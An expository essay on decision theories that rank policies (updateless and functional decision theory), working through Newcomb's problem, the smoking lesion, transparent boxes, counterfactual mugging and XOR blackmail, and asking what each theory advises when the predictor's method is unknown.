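# Decision theories that evaluate policies, and what they advise when the predictor's method is unknown

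## What is Newcomb's problem, and what does it leave unsaid about the predictor?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theories rank the acts open to the agent at the moment of choice. Among newer theories, updateless decision theory ranks policies, which are rules that assign an act to each situation the agent might observe, and functional decision theory ranks the possible outputs of the agent's whole decision procedure. These theories matter most when someone has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction, and Newcomb's problem is the standard example.

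The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in the early 1960s. It reached philosophers through a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed which she will do. Before going away, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and nothing if it expected two-boxing.

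| | Opaque box holds the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is, and that many on each side think the other side silly. Philosophers still disagree. In a 2020 survey, 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one.

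### Two ways to calculate

Nozick put no number on the predictor's accuracy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets it at 99%, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Here, 99% accuracy means that the prediction has a 99% chance of being right, whichever option the player chooses.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome. The player supposes that she has one-boxed, asks how likely the million then is, and does the same for two-boxing:

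- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a wide margin. (There is a small exception. A player who is already certain that she will two-box has no well-defined expectation for the other act.)

The predictor need not be nearly this accurate for an evidential theorist to prefer one box. If its accuracy is *a*, she values one-boxing at *a* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 + (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000, since a two-boxer gets the visible thousand for certain and the million only if the predictor is wrong. One-boxing is worth more when 2*a* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, or when *a* is above 0.5005. This threshold depends on the prizes. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, cut the large prize to $10,000 on the ground that a million might be as much a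 curse as a blessing, which raises the threshold to 0.55.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The player's choice comes after the predictor has left, so it cannot cause the million to be there or not. Let *p* be the probability, by the player's lights, that the opaque box is full. That probability stays the same for both acts:

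- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is. The accuracy of the predictor has dropped out altogether.

An example shows the appeal of this reasoning. Suppose a friend of the player can see into the opaque box and wants her to leave with as much money as possible. The friend will advise her to take both boxes whether or not the million is there. The player knows this without asking, so ignoring the advice seems hard to justify.

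One-boxers answer that people who reason this way get about $1,000, while people who take one box get about $1,000,000. Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor has offered better options to people with an irrational disposition, and that someone who faces worse options can still choose the best of them. With this reply alone, two-boxers could excuse any theory that loses money, so they also need a case in which one-boxing reasoning plainly goes wrong.

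### The smoking lesion

The usual candidate is the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. An agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

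CDT recommends smoking. If *q* is her probability of having the lesion, her chance of escaping cancer is 0.99 − 0.98*q* whether or not she smokes, and smoking adds $1,000.

On the standard reading, EDT advises against smoking. Smokers have the lesion more often than abstainers do, so her own smoking would be evidence that she has it. The story gives no figures for this, but suppose for illustration that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion. Then her chance of escaping cancer is 10.8% given that she smokes and 89.2% given that she abstains, and EDT values smoking at $109,000 and abstaining at $892,000. EDT favours abstaining whenever the lesion is more than about a tenth of a percentage point more common among smokers than among abstainers.

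This looks like a mistake, because giving up a pleasure does not change whether she has the lesion. Some defenders of EDT deny that their theory has this result, arguing that an agent who notices her own craving already has any evidence that her choice could provide. Even if they are right, the case is a clear example of a choice that is correlated with a prize it does not control.

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem have similar payoffs. In both, something the agent's act cannot affect settles whether she gets the large prize, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. Two-boxers conclude that the same reasoning applies to both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They imagine offering a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) the chance to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its prediction, and to not smoking before any cancer spreads. She will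 accept the first offer, which makes the million much more likely, but refuse the second, which would cost her the $1,000 and leave her odds of cancer unchanged. They argue that the two cases must therefore differ in some way that matters to decision. Their explanation is that the predictor builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about what she will do, while a lesion does not.

That explanation is plausible for a predictor who works in the way they describe. Does Newcomb's?

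### What the story says about the predictor

Nozick says little about the predictor. He asks the reader to imagine a being whose predictions she has enormous confidence in, and suggests it could be a visitor from another planet with advanced science. The being has often predicted her choices correctly and has never, to her knowledge, got one wrong. It has also often been right about other people facing the two boxes, many of them similar to her. Nozick says one could tell a longer story, but its only purpose would be to make the reader almost certain that this prediction will be correct too. In a note, he adds that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to choose at random.

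All of this is evidence that the being predicts well, but it doesn't explain how. Nozick comes closest to explaining it in another note, where he remarks that some earlier state of the player partly explains both her act and the contents of the box. That state could be the complete state of her brain, from which a good enough scientist could work out each step of her deliberation, or it could be a single gene.

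The statement of the problem is incomplete even as statistics. Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, a paper first published in 1975, objected that the usual description leaves out probabilities that an expected-utility calculation needs. "90% of one-boxers were predicted correctly" starts from the people who took one box and counts how many of them the predictor got right. "90% of one-box predictions were correct" starts from the predictions. The two figures can be far apart, as in this invented record of 1,000 players:

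| | Took one box | Took both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to take one box | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Predicted to take both boxes | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The rows of the table show that the predictor was right in 90 of its 100 one-box predictions and 810 of its 900 two-box predictions, which is 90% in each case. But the first column shows that of the 180 people who took one box, only 90, or half, found the million.

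EDT needs the column figures, because the player is asking what to expect given her act. In this record it still recommends one box, since one-boxers averaged $500,000 and two-boxers about $13,200. But the 90% accuracy along the rows does not guarantee that result. Suppose there are 100,000 players and the predictor expects only ten of them to one-box. Nine of those ten do, and the other takes both boxes. Of the 99,990 it expects to two-box, 89,991 do and 9,999 take one box. Each kind of prediction is again correct 90% of the time, but only nine of the 10,008 one-boxers receive the $1,000,000. One-boxers average about $900 and two-boxers about $1,011, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

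It is also not enough to know the predictor's accuracy for only one of the two choices. A predictor who rolls a ten-sided die and predicts one-boxing on nine of the faces will be right about 90% of one-boxers. It will also fill the box for 90% of two-boxers, who get $1,000 more on average. An overall success rate is not enough either. If 99% of people two-box, a predictor can be right 99% of the time by predicting that everyone will two-box, and then nobody finds the million.

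This much is easy to fix. The calculation that gave $990,000 and $11,000 was based on the assumption of 99% accuracy for each act separately, and most writers intend something similar. But that assumption does not explain why the figures hold.

### Why the prediction matches the choice

Mackie, who called the predictor "the seer", considered the ways such a record of correct predictions could have come about and found that the sensible choice depends on which one occurred.

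In some versions of the problem, the choice causally affects the money. The predictor might always put the prize in the closed box and remove it through a hidden trapdoor when the player reaches for both. Causes might run backwards in time. The same player might play many rounds, with the predictor learning from each one. In all of these versions the player should take one box, and CDT agrees, because taking both causes the loss of a large prize. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, uses game theory to argue similarly that the player should take one box if the game repeats indefinitely and both boxes if it is played only once.

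In other versions, advice is irrelevant. The seer might be a hypnotist who fills the box or leaves it empty, then makes the player choose accordingly. Taking both boxes would be best if she could do it, but she can't choose freely. Mackie thinks an infallible psychologist creates a similar difficulty, because the player's character has already settled what she will do, and no argument about the rational choice will change that.

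In other versions, the seer's past success has no bearing on the present choice. The seer may have been lucky, or it may rely on hypnosis or psychology that usually works but that this player can escape. Mackie would take both boxes in these cases. If a player could reliably fool the seer, the best plan would be to appear committed to taking one box until the last moment and then take both.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. For instance, deliberation is not obviously pointless just because someone can foresee how it will end, since the psychologist may be foreseeing the deliberation itself. But Mackie's list does show that a perfect record of predictions is compatible with very different relations between the player's choice and the money.

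Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, attribute the whole dispute to what the problem leaves unsaid about the predictor. They model the problem as a Bayes net, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached, and show that the two recommendations assume different nets. The one-boxer assumes that the player settles her choice and the prediction matches it with some given accuracy, while the two-boxer assumes that the predictor settles the prediction and the player's choice is independent of it. These assumptions cannot both be right, because if choice and prediction are independent, one-boxers find the million exactly as often as two-boxers do, whereas a predictor who is 99% accurate about each group fills the box for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers.

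This diagnosis helps explain some disagreements, but it is not quite fair to CDT. A causal decision theorist can accept the 99% and the 1% and still two-box, just as she can accept that smokers in the imaginary world die more often and still smoke. She can agree that her choice and the prediction are correlated, but she believes the correlation gives her no reason to one-box, because one-boxing does not cause the million to be there. Filling in more probabilities therefore won't settle the matter. The question is whether the prediction depends on her decision in a sense weaker than causation but stronger than correlation.

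Yudkowsky and Soares think that it does, and they call the relation subjunctive dependence. When they state Newcomb's problem, however, they mention only the predictor's 99% record. They add the mechanism later, when they write, "We can assume that the predictor builds a representation of the agent". That is a natural assumption about a good predictor, but the problem can be stated without it.

Suppose the predictor scans the player's brain the night before and runs a detailed simulation of her thinking about the two boxes. If her way of deciding had led to the other answer, the simulation would have too, and the predictor would have made the other prediction. This is a *tracking prediction*, meaning one that would have been different if the agent's decision procedure had given a different output.

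Suppose instead that the predictor looks only at passports. It has found that 99% of the citizens of one country take one box and 99% of the citizens of another take both, and it fills the boxes accordingly. This is a *trait-based prediction*, one based on a feature that correlates with the choice but would not change with it. A player who reasoned her way to the other choice would still hold the same passport, so the predictor would have put the same amount in the box. Committing to one-boxing a week in advance would not help her either, because it would not change her passport.

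If equal numbers from each country play, the passport reader is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. A player who knows only those figures cannot tell whether she faces the passport reader or the simulator.

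## What does it mean to choose a policy instead of an act?

The simulator and the passport reader have both made their predictions by the time the player stands in front of the boxes. CDT and EDT rank the acts still open to her. She could instead compare the ways of responding that she might have had all along, judging each by how well it does given how the predictor would have reacted to it.

An act is something an agent does on one occasion, such as taking both boxes. A policy specifies what she would do in each situation she might face, including those that never arise. "Take one box if I see the million, and both if I don't" is a policy. A decision procedure is the method that produces her choices, such as a calculation, a habit or a rule of thumb. Two people can share a policy but reach it by different procedures.

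One of these can be good when the others are not. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) gives the example of chess. Checkmate decides who has won, but a player who wants to win does better to follow rules such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, the best procedure for a human being is probably a collection of rough heuristics, because nobody can work out expected utilities all day. The best procedure also depends on the surroundings, so in a world that burned functional decision theorists at the stake, it would be best to use some other theory.

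MacAskill therefore proposes to evaluate each kind of thing separately, always by causal standards. On his view, it may be best to be the sort of person who cooperates, even if cooperating on this occasion is the wrong act. Policy theories instead hold that if a policy is the best one to have, the act it assigns to the present situation is the right act.

### When both boxes are transparent

This disagreement is hard to see in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because EDT recommends one-boxing without considering policies. Yudkowsky and Soares use a variant by Gary Drescher that makes it clearer. The prizes are the same, but both boxes are transparent, so the player sees whether the million is there before she chooses. The predictor put it there only if it expected her to take one box after seeing it. What she would do if she saw an empty box makes no difference.

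She might see either of two things and could respond to each in two ways, so she has four possible policies. Suppose the predictor has a 99% chance of being right about how she would respond to a full box, whichever policy she has.

| Policy | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One box either way | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
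| Both boxes either way | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when the million is there and take it when the million is not. This beats always one-boxing by only $10 on average, because she gains the extra $1,000 only in the rare cases where the predictor mistakenly leaves out the million. The policy would still beat always two-boxing if the predictor were right only 50.03% of the time.

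Now suppose she looks and sees the million. She gets $1,001,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes one. CDT recommends taking both, and this time EDT does too, because her choice can't be evidence about something she already sees. But a player who follows either theory will usually find the box empty, and her policy is worth $11,000 on average.

Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for leaving the thousand behind, and rely most on the familiar one that one-boxers get rich. They also argue that a follower of CDT would bind herself to one-boxing if she could do so before the prediction, as in ordinary Newcomb's problem, and that here a follower of EDT would too. They think it must then be rational to act as though one had made that commitment. They also point out that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold, which is odd because free information should not make a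 rational agent worse off.

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives the orthodox reply that one-boxers are irrational even though most of them end up rich. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have changed the standard by judging a pattern of behaviour on how good it is for the agent who has it, and they would probably accept that description. The argument from binding does not settle which standard is right, because a player who has bound herself can no longer take both boxes, while the player here still can.

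### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who would take both transparent boxes have the opposite reaction to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The hitchhiker values being rescued at $1,000,000.

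Once she is in the city, paying gets her nothing, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. If she follows either theory and can foresee this, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent Newcomb problem with a different story. Reaching the city corresponds to seeing the full box, being abandoned by the driver corresponds to seeing it empty, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 on the table. If the $1,000 counts as the hitchhiker's until she pays it, the figures are also the same. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and a policy of refusing is worth $11,000.

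Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people would pay the driver but take both boxes because death is vivid in the hitchhiker story and the cash is vivid in Newcomb's problem, or because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That seems fair, but it also weakens the hitchhiker case as support for their own view. If people would pay out of gratitude, their reaction is weak evidence about whether paying is in the hitchhiker's interest.

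The hitchhiker story is also more specific than Newcomb's problem about how the prediction is made. The driver detects what the hitchhiker believes she will do, and can learn her policy from this only because she can work out what she would do in the city. A hitchhiker who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would get the ride and keep the money.

### Choosing by the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) turns the calculation in the table into a general rule. Wei Dai first described it in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote it out precisely. Let *f* be a policy and *E* a complete history of how things might go. The expected utility of the policy is

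EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum runs over all possible histories. *U*(*E*) is the utility of a history, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that this history would occur if the agent's algorithm implemented *f*. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility before she observes anything. When an observation arrives, she looks up what that policy assigns to it and does that.

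This is Dai's second version, UDT1.1. The original compared possible outputs only for the input the agent had actually received, which can cause trouble when copies of an agent need to coordinate. Suppose two copies wake in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and win a prize only if one presses a left button and the other a right button. A copy who considers only her own room has no reason to prefer either button until she has a view about what happens in the other. If both copies rank whole policies, they can settle on "left in room 1, right in room 2". (Another policy is equally good, but since they run the same calculation they will break the tie in the same way.)

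UDT is easiest to picture using a game tree with one player. Some branch points are settled by chance and others by the player's choice, and each path ends in a payoff. A policy tells her what to do at every point where she might have to move, and UDT recommends the policy with the highest expected payoff, calculated from the root of the tree. Game theorists usually also require each later choice to be the best one from the point where she makes it. UDT drops this requirement, which would rule out leaving $1,000 beside a visible million.

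Abram Demski, a researcher who defended UDT in a comment on MacAskill's critique, says UDT "gets the most utility" in the sense that it gets the highest expected value by its own prior, the probabilities it held before any observation. He considers this clear for one-player game trees, but not yet for games with several players or for agents who are uncertain about logic and mathematics.

An agent who uses her prior to choose a policy can still act on what she learns, because a policy can specify different acts for different observations. MacAskill worries that relying on the prior would lead her to choose badly after she learns more. In MacAskill's example, someone starts out thinking she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. Demski replies that the prior is used to rank policies, and "eat whichever I turn out to like" is one of them. If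 she began 60% confident that she prefers avocado, then by her prior, always choosing avocado has a 60% chance of giving her the sandwich she prefers. Choosing after the tasting is certain to do so, so it is the better policy even by her prior.

UDT usually recommends the same acts as updating on the evidence. The expected value of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation. Each term is the probability of making that observation multiplied by the expected payoff of the act the policy assigns to it. When each act affects only its own payoff, the agent can maximize each term separately, which is what an agent who updates does anyway. Transparent Newcomb is an exception because the act assigned to "full" also affects the probability of seeing a full box. Taking both boxes when the box is full earns an extra $1,000, but a policy of doing so makes a full box much less likely.

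An act can also affect the payoff after a different observation. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009 according to *Timeline of decision theory*, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor gives her $10,000 only if it predicted that she would pay on heads. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. So UDT recommends paying, even after she sees the coin land heads and knows she will get nothing back.

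Followers of CDT and EDT would refuse at that point, though they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* gives this inconsistency as a reason for the theory. Many people still find the payment absurd. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of it as cooperation with one's past self. This makes the same recommendation less strange and shifts the debate to whether an agent owes her past self $100.

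### What the agent must already know

The coin's probability of one half is an ordinary prior that any decision theory would need. UDT also requires an estimate of how the prediction varies with the policy. Let *d* be the probability that the predictor expects payment if her policy is to pay, minus the probability that it expects payment if her policy is to refuse. Paying raises her expected winnings on tails by ½ × $10,000 × *d* and costs ½ × $100 on heads, so it is worthwhile only if *d* is greater than 0.01. If the predictor is equally likely to expect payment either way, *d* is zero and paying loses $50 on average.

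These accounts do not fully explain where *d* comes from. Dai writes the problem as a computer program that includes a prediction function, and says that the agent must look inside the function and work out how accurate it is. Dai assigns this job to a "mathematical intuition" module but leaves open how the module should handle uncertainty about mathematics. McAllister notes that the agent does not need access to the predictor's code, as long as she can somehow assign the probabilities *M*(*f*, *E*). The formal theory does not cover how she does so. *Another attempt to explain UDT* also says openly that the decision affects both the heads and the tails outcomes "by assumption".

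The same gap appears with transparent boxes. Suppose the passport reader fills them, and the chance of a full box is *r* whatever the player's policy. Always two-boxing then has an expected payoff *r* × $1,000 higher than one-boxing only when the box is full, so UDT recommends always taking both boxes, even if the passport reader was right about 99% of past players.

Drawing a game tree for each predictor shows the difference. In the simulator's tree, the trial run is an extra point at which the player's policy selects a move, and that move helps determine which box she later sees. In the other tree, the passport reader appears only as a chance event near the root. Someone who knows only the predictor's record does not know which tree to draw.

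Even a small change in what the predictor is trying to predict can change how the policies rank. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's earlier version of the transparent case, the predictor fills the box if it expects that the player will actually take one box, rather than that the player would do so on seeing the million. The policy "one box if full, both if empty" would then make either prediction come true. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assumes that the predictor will leave the box empty in that situation. On that assumption, this policy, which came top in the table, earns about $1,000, while one-boxing regardless still earns about a million.

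### Other theories in the family

Several philosophers had reached similar ideas without thinking about algorithms. David Gauthier, in work from the 1980s and 1990s, focused mainly on agreements and threats. A person disposed to keep her agreements will receive offers that an opportunist won't, provided other people can tell them apart. Gauthier argued that if this disposition is the best one to have, then acting on it is rational too, even when keeping a particular agreement leaves her worse off. In his account, other people predict what she will do by reading her character. That is realistic, but we can't assume that a predictor whose method is unknown does the same.

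Meacham argues for choosing policies with an example that doesn't involve a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. A slice is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but if she takes infinitely many slices God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking any given slice makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. If she decides about them one by one, she takes them all and ends up at −9, whereas a policy of stopping after a hundred slices would have left her in Eden with almost the whole apple.

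Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the example, blame the disaster on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on her decision theory. Meacham objects that this amounts to saying she would do better in a different situation. In the alternative Meacham describes, Eve judges complete strategies by her initial beliefs and utilities and performs whatever act she would have bound herself to. She needs no prior commitment or special willpower. Meacham called this committal decision theory in the 2009 draft and cohesive decision theory in the version published in 2010.

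The rule also has an awkward result. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects she would start drinking if she went. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she doesn't expect to follow the rest of the strategy. Meacham accepts that this is counterintuitive. Any theory that ranks policies on the assumption that the agent will follow them has the same problem.

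Meacham's theory comes in causal and evidential versions, so it leaves open how a strategy must be linked to the prediction. The causal version evaluates a strategy by what it would bring about. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, no strategy she could have bound herself to would have influenced the prediction, so this version recommends taking both boxes in ordinary Newcomb's problem. The evidential version requires only a correlation, but its advice depends heavily on how early her "initial" beliefs are. Meacham considers using the beliefs she ought to have with no evidence. With those beliefs, she doesn't know her nationality, so a one-boxing strategy would be evidence that she comes from the one-boxing country. The evidential version could then recommend one-boxing against the passport reader even after she has checked her passport.

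In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) tries to justify one-boxing within CDT. The usual causal diagram of Newcomb's problem shows the act but leaves out the state of mind that produces it. Spohn adds that state, the agent's being decided, and draws arrows from it to both the act and the prediction. In this diagram, being decided to take one box causes the million to be there, so a causal decision theorist should be decided on one box. Spohn calls this kind of diagram a reflexive model because it includes the agent's own decision among the causes.

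The idea is more natural in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, where a scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next day. The agent has to decide early, and a brain scanner checks whether she has. In Newcomb's problem, however, she may not hear about the boxes until after the prediction. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of the account. It fits a predictor who has observed the agent's steady rationality, but it doesn't connect her decision with a prediction based on her passport. Spohn also agrees with CDT that if a gene causes both smoking and cancer, there is no point in abstaining from smoking.

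*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) does not require the early commitment. It treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation, which both the agent's brain and the predictor's model of her can carry out. In the causal diagram, this output has its own node, with arrows to the act and to the prediction, and the agent chooses as if she were setting that node. No arrow runs from the node to a gene that merely makes some choice more common. An agent who follows the theory therefore one-boxes against a predictor who models her, but ignores a gene that is only correlated with what she does.

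Timeless decision theory selects an act for the agent's current state of knowledge, whereas UDT selects a policy that covers every state of knowledge she could be in. An agent who follows timeless decision theory and has already seen the coin land heads in counterfactual mugging will therefore consider only what happens on heads, and refuse to pay. Functional decision theory (FDT) keeps the idea of a shared computation but treats observations differently. When Yudkowsky and Soares's agent sees a full box, she considers what else would be different if her procedure responded to that observation with another output. If the output were "take both", the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty, so she takes one. Yudkowsky and Soares rank single outputs in their calculations, but they say their preferred version of FDT ranks policies, which makes a difference only in some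 problems with several agents.

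## How does functional decision theory decide which correlations count?

When an agent who follows FDT imagines taking both boxes, she imagines the opaque box empty, but when she imagines smoking, her chance of having the lesion stays the same. The two correlations may be equally strong, so she needs some way to decide which to carry over into the imagined case. EDT carries over every correlation, and CDT only those that the act itself produces. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a rule between these extremes, as do Levinstein and Soares (2020) in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

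### Calculators

Suppose two working calculators are both adding 6288 and 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too. No signal passes between them, and their circuits may differ, but they agree because they compute the same function. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. If the sum had come out differently, both displays would have been different.

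Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the link between calculators that give the same answers need not be causal. Calculators on Earth all go back to the same few inventions, so shared history could explain why they agree. But humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe could each discover arithmetic and build calculators, and those would agree as well. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a mathematical function is.

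Functional decision theory still counts causal dependence. Suppose a scribe watches a calculator and writes down whatever it displays. Her note depends on the display causally and also subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different.

Now suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. Their colours match, but neither depends on the other, because if the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

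This last example is easier than the cases that matter, because the calculators match by chance. There are reasons why smokers have the lesion more often than abstainers and why the passport reader's predictions come true. But a correlation can have an explanation and still fail FDT's test. If one factory had dyed both calculators, seeing that one was pink would be evidence about the other's color, but repainting the Paris calculator would still not change the one in Tokyo.

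To apply the test to choices, Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision procedure as a function too, one that takes in an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT recommends defecting, which earns $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An agent who follows FDT notices that she and her twin are carrying out the same reasoning and so will make the same choice. She cooperates because she gets more if both cooperate than if both defect.

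Yudkowsky and Soares treat the predictor's model of the player in Newcomb's problem as a less reliable twin of the player. Errors in the model weaken the dependence without removing it, just as a calculator's output still depends on arithmetic even if a cosmic ray occasionally causes an error. They say the theory's main drawback relative to CDT is that an agent who imagines a different output is imagining something impossible, because a function cannot return anything other than what it does return.

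### The equation

To calculate with this idea, Yudkowsky and Soares use causal graphs, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A graph has a node for each variable, with arrows from each node to the variables that directly depend on it. *Decision theory*, a 2009 post on LessWrong, explains the method using the example of a beach. The season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come. To work out how busy the beach would have been last Wednesday if it had been sunny, you set the weather node to "sunny", ignore the arrow leading into it, and recompute everything downstream. The day and the season stay the same, since imagining a sunny day is no reason to imagine a different time of year. Pearl writes this operation as "do".

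The post points out that an agent who reasons this way about her own choice still has to decide which node to set. It could be her action, the physical workings of her brain, or the output of the abstract computation that her brain carries out. CDT sets the action, while FDT sets the output of the computation. With the notation slightly simplified, Yudkowsky and Soares's equation is

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximizes E(*V* | do(*F* = *a*)).

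*P* is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in her model of the world, *G* is the graph that connects them, and *x* is what she has observed. *V* is the utility of the outcome. *F* is a node in the graph that represents what FDT outputs when given exactly these inputs. She uses the equation as follows:

1. Pick one of the available acts and set *F* to it.
2. Follow the arrows out of *F* and recompute the probability of everything they reach, leaving the rest of the model alone.
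3. Work out the expected utility of the result.
4. Do the same for the other acts, and output the one with the highest figure.

Her model can have a node for the result of a calculation that uses the model without being circular, because she only needs a name for that result and does not have to know its value in advance. A theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

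The corresponding equation for CDT maximizes E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*), which sets the node for her act instead of the node for her procedure's output. A follower of CDT updates her beliefs on what she sees and then compares acts. In FDT, the observation instead determines which node to set, such as her procedure's output for the input "full" or for "empty". This is how FDT can recommend one-boxing even when she can see the million.

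### Same equation, different arrows

As in timeless decision theory, the graph of Newcomb's problem has one arrow from *F* to the player's act and another from *F* to the prediction. Setting *F* to "one box" makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 0.01, so the expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as EDT's. A follower of CDT draws a similar graph, with her predisposition in place of *F*, but sets the act. This cuts the arrow from her predisposition to the act, so the probability that the box is full is the same whichever act she sets.

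Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a player who follows FDT shouldn't switch to taking both boxes for the extra $1,000, even though she will soon be confident that she is going to take one box and that the million is therefore there. She would still be comparing the same two hypothetical cases, and in the one where she takes both boxes, her procedure has returned "both boxes" and the predictor has probably foreseen it. Whenever she imagines her act changing, she also imagines the output of her procedure changing, but she doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time.

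The smoking lesion problem is harder to diagram. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion changes what the agent wants, so that she values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. The lesion thus determines which of two decision procedures she runs, one with a smoker's preferences or one without. She cannot tell by introspection which one she is running.

Take an agent who is in fact running the smoker's procedure, and let *p* be her probability of having the lesion. Her chance of avoiding cancer is 1% with the lesion and 99% without it, which is worth $10,000 or $990,000. Leaving out a term that is the same for both options, the equation gives:

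- Smoke: *p* × $11,000 + (1 − *p*) × $990,000
- Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × $990,000

Smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, because this procedure controls what she does only if she has the lesion. If *p* is 0.2, the totals are $794,200 for smoking and $794,000 for not smoking. No arrow leads from the output of either procedure to the cancer, so *p* is the same in both lines.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think the smoking lesion problem is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers drop it. They argue that it requires an agent who does not know her own desires. They also think it is unfair to EDT, because nobody in a population of EDT followers would smoke, so the correlation that is supposed to mislead them would disappear.

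They prefer a case called XOR blackmail, whose graph contains each kind of dependence. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfectly accurate and honest predictor finds out whether it does. It then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will refuse.

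Once she has the letter, paying would be proof that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying. In the FDT graph, *F* and the termites each have an arrow to the letter, but there is no arrow from *F* to the termites. She will receive the letter only when her house is sound if she is disposed to pay, and only when it has termites if she is disposed to refuse. Her disposition affects when the letter comes but not how likely an infestation is, and paying costs her $1,000 each time the house is sound. FDT therefore recommends refusing.

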